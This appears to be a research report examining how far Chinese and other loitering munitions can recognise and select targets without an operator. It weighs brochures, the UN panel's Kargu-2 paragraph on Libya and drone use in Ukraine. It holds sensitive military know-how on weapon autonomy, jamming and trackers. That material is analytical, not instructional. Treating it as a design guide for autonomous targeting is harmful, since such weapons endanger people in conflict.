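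Norinco showed its FL60A at IDEX, an arms fair in Abu Dhabi, in 2025. Shephard's *IDEX 2025* (2025), by a specialist reporter who visited the stands, describes a tube-launched munition with folding wings and reports no claim that it can recognise targets. Norinco also brought a drone called the CR3A Dark Swarm. Despite the name, Shephard describes a single aircraft that drops grenades, three from each of its two arms.

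The ASN-301, another Chinese munition at the fair, resembles Israel's Harpy and homes in on radar signals, so it provides little evidence about whether Chinese software can recognise a truck.

Readers can misread the word "independently" in a similar way. *China developing long-range loitering munition* (Kadidal and Udoshi) reports that Aerospace CH UAV, a CASC subsidiary, announced a very long-range loitering munition on 20 July 2023 and promised "a number of new functions". *China's CH UAV develops new-type loitering munition with super-long-range* (Liu, 2023) says that its tasks include relaying communications, jamming radars, striking targets that may soon move, and checking damage, and that it can do these "either independently or collaborating with other weapons". In context, "independently" means without other weapons, and the phrase does not indicate whether the munition can fly without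 an operator.

Brochures and press reports that don't mention target recognition are weak evidence that a munition lacks it. A seller with reliable recognition software would have a reason to advertise it. But brochures are short, reporters summarise them, and an army may order software that the export version does not have. Bode and Watts also found few references to AI for other countries' munitions, so Chinese sellers are not unusual in rarely mentioning it.

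The Sunflower 200 looks like Iran's Shahed-136, and the Chinese firm COBTec says it has a range of 1,500 kilometres and an endurance of ten hours. Shephard's reporter obtained a brochure at IDEX that lists an "AI thermal and visible seeker head", which takes up part of the 40-kilogram payload. The brochure is a good source, but the phrase does not specify what the AI does.

If the Sunflower can recognise vehicles, it could search for targets far behind the front. An ordinary direct radio link would fall far short of 1,500 kilometres, so an operator would need a satellite or relay to approve a target. But such weapons usually fly to coordinates that people enter before launch, and the seeker might only correct the end of the flight so that the munition hits the right building. In that case, a person has chosen the specific target, possibly days in advance, even though nobody is watching when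 the munition hits.

The clearest claim of recognition is for a much smaller product. Hosford reports that Xuzhou Shuotai Technology advertises its V-4100 as an "AI visual module" with "autonomous target recognition" for a 10-inch quadcopter. The company presents the combination as an "AI visual strike" first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using video from its camera. Hosford finds it hard to imagine a civilian market for this and thinks the company is probably looking for military contracts, which would give it a reason to make the module sound as capable as possible.

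The advertisement, as Hosford quotes it, uses the specific term "recognition" but lists no target classes and gives no precision or recall. It could describe a module that follows a truck the pilot has marked, one that suggests trucks to the pilot, or one that selects a truck itself.

Swarm-2 first appeared at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024. Sellers will have another chance to make more precise claims at the next show there, which runs from 7 to 13 December 2026, according to Xinhua. By asking whether the munition will strike anything if nobody touches the controls after launch, buyers could learn more than they would from most brochures.

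## Evidence from combat use of similar weapons

No public report appears to show a Chinese loitering munition's recognition software choosing a target in combat. Even well-documented combat strikes by these munitions are hard to find. Better evidence comes from weapons made in Turkey, Russia, Israel, Poland and the United States, including Turkey's Kargu and Russia's KUB-BLA, the two weapons that CETC's engineers gave as examples of the AI generation.

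### Chinese drones in other countries' wars

Chinese armed drones have appeared in civil wars. According to The Independent, Reuters identified three Chinese-made CH-95s in 2025 at Nyala airport in Sudan, where the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces were launching drones. Military Africa (2026) reports that the Sudanese army shot down a CH-95 in July 2026. But the CH-95 is a reusable, long-endurance aircraft, so these cases provide no evidence about loitering munitions.

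Other drones in Sudan are more relevant but harder to trace. Images from May 2025 showed long-range, delta-wing attack drones that resembled models from several countries. Military Africa also describes "loitering munition swarms" at Nyala, and notes that satellite images show a drone's type but not always its payload or purpose. A photograph of munitions beside a runway cannot show whether they can coordinate in flight or recognise targets.

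The evidence from Myanmar is similarly unclear. *Made in China* (Aung Thura, 2025), an article on the news site The Irrawaddy, describes the military government's growing use of drones. China denies selling them directly. According to Janes, a one-way attack drone that hit a school there in January 2025 was made in Myanmar.

The public record on the FH-901 is the company's film of a strike on a tank. Asia Times writes that controllers guided the munition onto the tank, which would mean that a person chose the target, but this is a journalist's description of an advertisement. According to Shephard, the Sunflower 200 first appeared at an arms fair in Russia in 2023. The country was at war at the time, but the appearance does not show that Russia bought or used the weapon.

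### A catalogue of 24 munitions

Bode and Watts offer the most systematic public comparison of loitering munitions, although it ends in April 2023. They chose 24 from ten countries to cover major producers, newer producers and weapons with combat records. Two of the 24, the CH-901 and the WS-43, are Chinese. For each weapon, they recorded what public sources said about navigation, target recognition and the operator's role. They preferred manufacturers' brochures and defence ministries' statements, then used news reports, other catalogues and social media. Chinese and Russian speakers helped them with sources in those languages.

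All 24 munitions appeared to have some automated navigation. The maker or someone else claimed some form of target or object recognition for at least eight: the Kargu-2 and Alpagu from Turkey, the KUB-BLA from Russia, the Switchblade 300 and 600 from the United States, and one each from South Korea, Taiwan and Australia. Neither of the two Chinese munitions was among them.

The figure of eight out of 24 counts claims, some of which are weak. English-language reports often state that the KUB-BLA recognises and classifies targets with AI. Bode and Watts traced this claim to a fact sheet from the Kalashnikov Group, whose subsidiary ZALA Aero makes the munition. The sheet describes a recognition system that ZALA was developing but does not mention the KUB-BLA. This may explain why Chinese reviewers disagree about the weapon. Zhang and colleagues credit it with AI recognition, while Yu and colleagues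 list none.

The count of eight could also be too low, because it omits the Lancet-3, one of the two munitions for which Bode and Watts found references to AI. The absence of the CH-901 therefore shows only that public claims about its recognition software were scarce in early 2023.

Sellers also use "autonomous" to mean different things. The next table lists descriptions that Bode and Watts collected of munitions that armies have used, or probably used, in recent wars.

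| Munition | What the weapon reportedly does by itself | What the operator reportedly does |
|---|---|---|
| Harop (Israel) | Flies to the search area; can home in on radars | Selects a target on video |
| SkyStriker (Israel) | Finds and strikes "operator-designated" targets | Inspects the target; can abort until two seconds before impact |
| Orbiter 1K (Israel) | Searches an area, detects a target and destroys it, according to early coverage | Flies the munition or watches its video |
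| Warmate (Poland) | Attacks a selected target using video tracking | Assesses the target before the strike |
| Switchblade (United States) | Follows a chosen target, even if it moves | Designates the target |
| Lancet-3 (Russia) | Finds and strikes "a given target" | Can inspect the target before the strike |

The makers of the SkyStriker and the Warmate both advertise them as "fully autonomous" in some respect, but in both descriptions an operator has already selected the target, which this report calls marking. Early coverage of the Orbiter 1K describes something closer to type-and-area, but its operator could still see the munition's sensor feed.

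### Why wreckage and video settle so little

In March 2022, photographs of unexploded KUB-BLAs from Kyiv circulated online. They showed a recognisable airframe and a warhead filled with metal balls, but could not show how the crews had given the munitions their targets.

The Kalashnikov Group says that the KUB-BLA flies to coordinates set by hand or based on "an image from a target guidance payload". Bode and Watts read the quoted phrase as software comparing the view with stored pictures of targets, in which case the software may select the object to strike. The phrase could also mean that an operator picks a point in a live image and the system calculates its coordinates. Wreckage of the weapon would be consistent with either reading.

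An intact computer might hold more evidence, if investigators could recover the software. They would still need the settings for that flight and, ideally, records from the control station. Bode and Watts add that outsiders do not know armies' rules for using these weapons. A manufacturer may promise that a person will approve each strike, but a crew facing jamming may attack without that approval.

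Video of an attack usually begins too late to show whether an operator had already marked the target. In several Lancet videos, soldiers run from the target seconds before impact, which suggests that they heard or saw the munition. Publishers also select videos of successful strikes, whereas the open-source group Oryx found that Lancets hit with varying accuracy.

Armenia's defence ministry said that an Azerbaijani Harop hit a bus carrying military volunteers in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, killing seven of them. Some journalists later asked whether these were the first people killed by a "killer robot". A bus does not emit radar signals, so the Harop presumably used its camera, and its maker says that an operator selects targets on the video. That makes it more likely that a person chose the target, but public sources do not show what the operator did.

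In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan reportedly flew old biplanes by remote control to make Armenian air defences switch on their radars, then struck the radars with Harops. This is good evidence that a munition can find a radar by its signal, but not that it can recognise a target that emits no radar signal, such as a truck.

### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

The most famous claim that a loitering munition attacked without an operator comes from one paragraph of a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored violations of the arms embargo. The report described the fighting in 2020, when Turkey supported the government in Tripoli against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar.

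According to that paragraph, combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons, of which it names the Kargu-2 as an example, hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops, along with other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2 is a seven-kilogram quadcopter from the Turkish company STM. The panel adds that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it calls a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

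Because the panel wrote "or", its wording does not attribute an attack on any particular convoy to a Kargu-2. The panel also does not describe any specific strike in which software found and chose the target.

An attack without a data link does not necessarily involve target recognition either. An operator could have marked a truck before the link ended, or entered the coordinates of a parked one before launch. STM had advertised the second method in a 2018 film as "fire-and-forget" attacks on coordinates. "Find" is the only one of the panel's three verbs that clearly implies the munition searched for its own target.

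However, the same film gives some support to the stronger reading. It appeared to show the Kargu detecting a stationary pick-up truck, which it then struck. STM also advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and learning algorithms. The Kargu-2 could therefore plausibly search for a type of target, but this does not prove that the ability was used.

The panel does not say whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Its phrase "significant casualties", which Bode and Watts take as a hint of deaths, describes losses of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. Those systems have crews, and attacks on convoys and retreating troops could easily have killed people. It is unclear whether anyone died in an attack where software had picked the target.

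The panel listed the Kargu-2 among Turkish arms transfers that broke the embargo and gave 27 May 2020 as the date of identification. Investigators can often identify a model from photographs of wreckage, and the panel identified one item in the same list this way with more than 80% confidence. Identifying a weapon is evidence that it was present, but does not show which mode its crew used.

### How the claim spread

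News organisations noticed the paragraph in late May 2021. *The Independent*'s "Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed" noted that the panel had not discussed possible deaths. KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, also pointed out that the panel does not explicitly say that anyone was killed. It quoted the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who wrote that if anyone had been killed, the death would "likely" be a historic first.

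Other accounts dropped the conditions. *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, treats the use of these weapons as something the UN had revealed. Its quotation from the panel omits the mention of combat drones and the "or" linking them to autonomous weapons, so a reader would think the panel had attributed all the attacks to autonomous weapons.

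STM denied the claim, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). STM's chief executive at the time, Hakan Güleryüz, said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. He also said that the drone's AI was used for navigation and for "designating and differentiating humans, animals, vehicles", so the company did claim some ability to classify objects.

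After the UN report, STM stopped calling the Kargu-2 autonomous in its advertising and stressed that the operator carries out the strike. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its language, not the technology. If they are right, neither version of the advertising is reliable evidence of what happened in Libya. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the weapon's autonomy before the controversy and a reason to understate it afterwards.

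The case is still useful for discussing the law if readers treat the facts as uncertain. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the panel's text for teaching, with a general warning that the facts in such texts "may not always be proven". The available evidence supports the Kargu-2's presence in Libya but does not establish that the munition selected its targets autonomously.

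### Machine vision in Ukraine after the link is lost

In Ukraine, machine vision has spread to small, cheap drones that pilots fly by video. Trackers are widely used to deal with a lost link. They steer the drone for the last stretch towards a vehicle the pilot has already marked.

This solves a guidance problem without handing over the choice of target, as long as the tracker does not switch to a similar vehicle.

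Another kind of drone searches for a target after losing contact with its operator, or without ever having had contact. Reports describe the Lancet-3 flying to a holding area and using its camera to find a target "without human guidance". The operator may have chosen the area and the type of target, but not the specific object. Bode and Watts found that the Lancet also let operators inspect a target before a strike, but they could not establish which method crews used.

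More recent research describes progress mostly in partial autonomy. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that Ukraine has made significant progress of this kind, particularly with aircraft, but that fully autonomous warfare remains an aspiration and human oversight is still critical in decisions to attack. *Ukraine’s Drone War*, Kasapoğlu's 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes a battle at "machine speed" but includes human command, along with drones and combat data, among the reasons for that speed.

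Russia takes available AI tools, tests them in combat and expands the use of those that work, according to a Small Wars Journal (2026) summary of Bondar (2026), *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. This process could improve both trackers and recognisers. A report that a drone "uses AI" does not show which of the two it carries.

A high hit rate does not show that a drone can recognize targets on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots launch 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them before impact. Without a tracker, those 60 miss and 30 of the other 40 hit, for a hit rate of 30%. With a tracker, 45 of the 60 also hit, and the rate rises to 75%. A pilot marked the vehicle in every case, so the improvement comes entirely from guidance, not from target recognition.

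A drone that searched for trucks by itself might also hit something 75% of the time, but an army would have to define a hit before comparing it with a drone whose pilot chooses the target. Suppose 75 of 100 attacks with pilot-chosen targets destroy a truck, but in 5 of those the tracker jumps to a neighbouring truck. The hit rate is 75% if any destroyed truck counts, or 70% if only the truck the pilot chose counts. A drone that chooses its own target has no pilot's choice to check the result against, so its hit rate would have to count enemy trucks, or lawful targets, and someone would have to establish afterwards which of the things it hit qualified.

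### Chinese parts in Russian and Ukrainian drones

Russia and Ukraine both depend on Chinese technology in their war. Russia Matters' *Chinese Drone Tech Fuels Both Sides of Russia-Ukraine War* (2025) argues that Ukraine's war effort uses it, in response to a Wall Street Journal editorial that accused Chinese suppliers of providing Russia with components and machinery for its weapons.

Chinese parts in a drone are weak evidence of whether a person or software chooses its targets. The Chinese-made modems reported in Russian drones could carry video to an operator or let drones share sensor data, but they can't recognise targets. A Chinese camera or computer could run software written in Russia or Ukraine, and the crew would decide whether the weapon needed approval before attacking. Such parts would be evidence of what Chinese factories can supply, but not of how the PLA operates its own munitions.

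### What Chinese observers have learned

Chinese military analysts follow the war closely. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) covers more than 90 Chinese-language texts from 45 publications, dated July 2022 to August 2026. The publications range from the newspaper of China's top military body to journals of state missile, shipbuilding and aircraft companies. According to the South China Morning Post, analysts usually described a new tactic within four months of its first use. The tactic generally took a year or more to reach the PLA's training, equipment or organisation.

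The study traces five innovations: attacks by unmanned boats, drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, small drones that intercept other drones, Ukraine's "Spiderweb" raid on Russian bomber bases, and the organisation of drone units. Onboard target recognition is not one of the five, so the study's time lags do not show how fast the PLA is adopting it.

The fibre-optic drones send video through a thin cable that they unwind in flight, which makes them much harder to jam and lets a pilot keep watching and choosing until impact. The cable is therefore an alternative to onboard recognition for dealing with jamming, but it limits the drone's range and can snag. It would also be awkward for 96 drones crossing one another's paths, so it does less to preserve the operator's role in a large swarm.

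Many of the Chinese analysts studied the war from the defender's side. The fastest lesson came from Spiderweb, in which Ukraine launched drones from inside Russia on 1 June 2025. Four and a half months later, a PLA brigade practised against a drone attack with more than 20 drone operators. Lee and Bondar link the two events, which is plausible, although Chinese state television did not mention Ukraine in its report on the exercise. However, the exercise concerned protection from drones, not software that selects their targets.

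Other accounts also focus on tactics and command. Defense One's *How China is adopting battlefield lessons from Ukraine* (2024) reports that PLA analysts took particular notice of a drone-assisted ambush of a Ukrainian tank. The *PLA Daily* articles on Ukraine's Delta system, which DroneXL describes, discuss the speed of command rather than target recognition.

The clearest use of the war in Ukraine for target recognition is in the laboratory, where Chinese teams have trained or tested tank detectors on pictures from the war. These researchers have learned what targets look like, but pictures of tanks cannot show them how an operator should check the software.

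### What carries over to Chinese weapons

Jamming affects any army that depends on radio links, so China has as much reason as Russia or Ukraine to move recognition on board. Zhang and colleagues want munitions that can continue their task without those links. Ukrainian experience suggests that tracking a marked target can meet part of this need. A Chinese munition that keeps flying after its link fails may therefore have only a tracker, and its behaviour alone would not prove that it chose the target.

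Sellers' descriptions of autonomy can be unreliable for Chinese weapons too. STM described much the same drone as autonomous in 2018 and as fully under an operator's control in 2021. CETC's claim of "autonomous strike" therefore deserves caution, as would any later assurance from CETC that an operator always approves strikes.

Accuracy results from these weapons are much less applicable to Chinese ones. A Russian tracker's success rate depends on its camera, its software and the skill of its crews, so it would be a poor estimate of the CH-901's. Russian and Ukrainian developers can also collect new pictures from the front, change their software and quickly see whether the changes work. The PLA can copy the idea but has no front where it can do this. Lee and Bondar consider testing new ideas without its own troops under pressure a serious problem for the PLA.

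The setting could also be very different. In simulated operations against Taiwan, the PLA has relied heavily on drones to support an amphibious landing, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield*. Small munitions could not fly across the strait from the mainland, so ships or aircraft would have to bring them closer. A larger drone can launch the FH-901 in flight, according to Chinese state media cited by Janes.

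An operator on the mainland would need a relay to see the munition's video. If the relay failed before anyone had marked a target, a tracker would have nothing to follow. The munition could return to a holding pattern, crash harmlessly, or search for a type of vehicle on its own. In Ukraine, a pilot a few kilometres away can often launch another drone. A landing force waiting on a beach for support might be less willing to wait for another attempt, which would make autonomous search more attractive.
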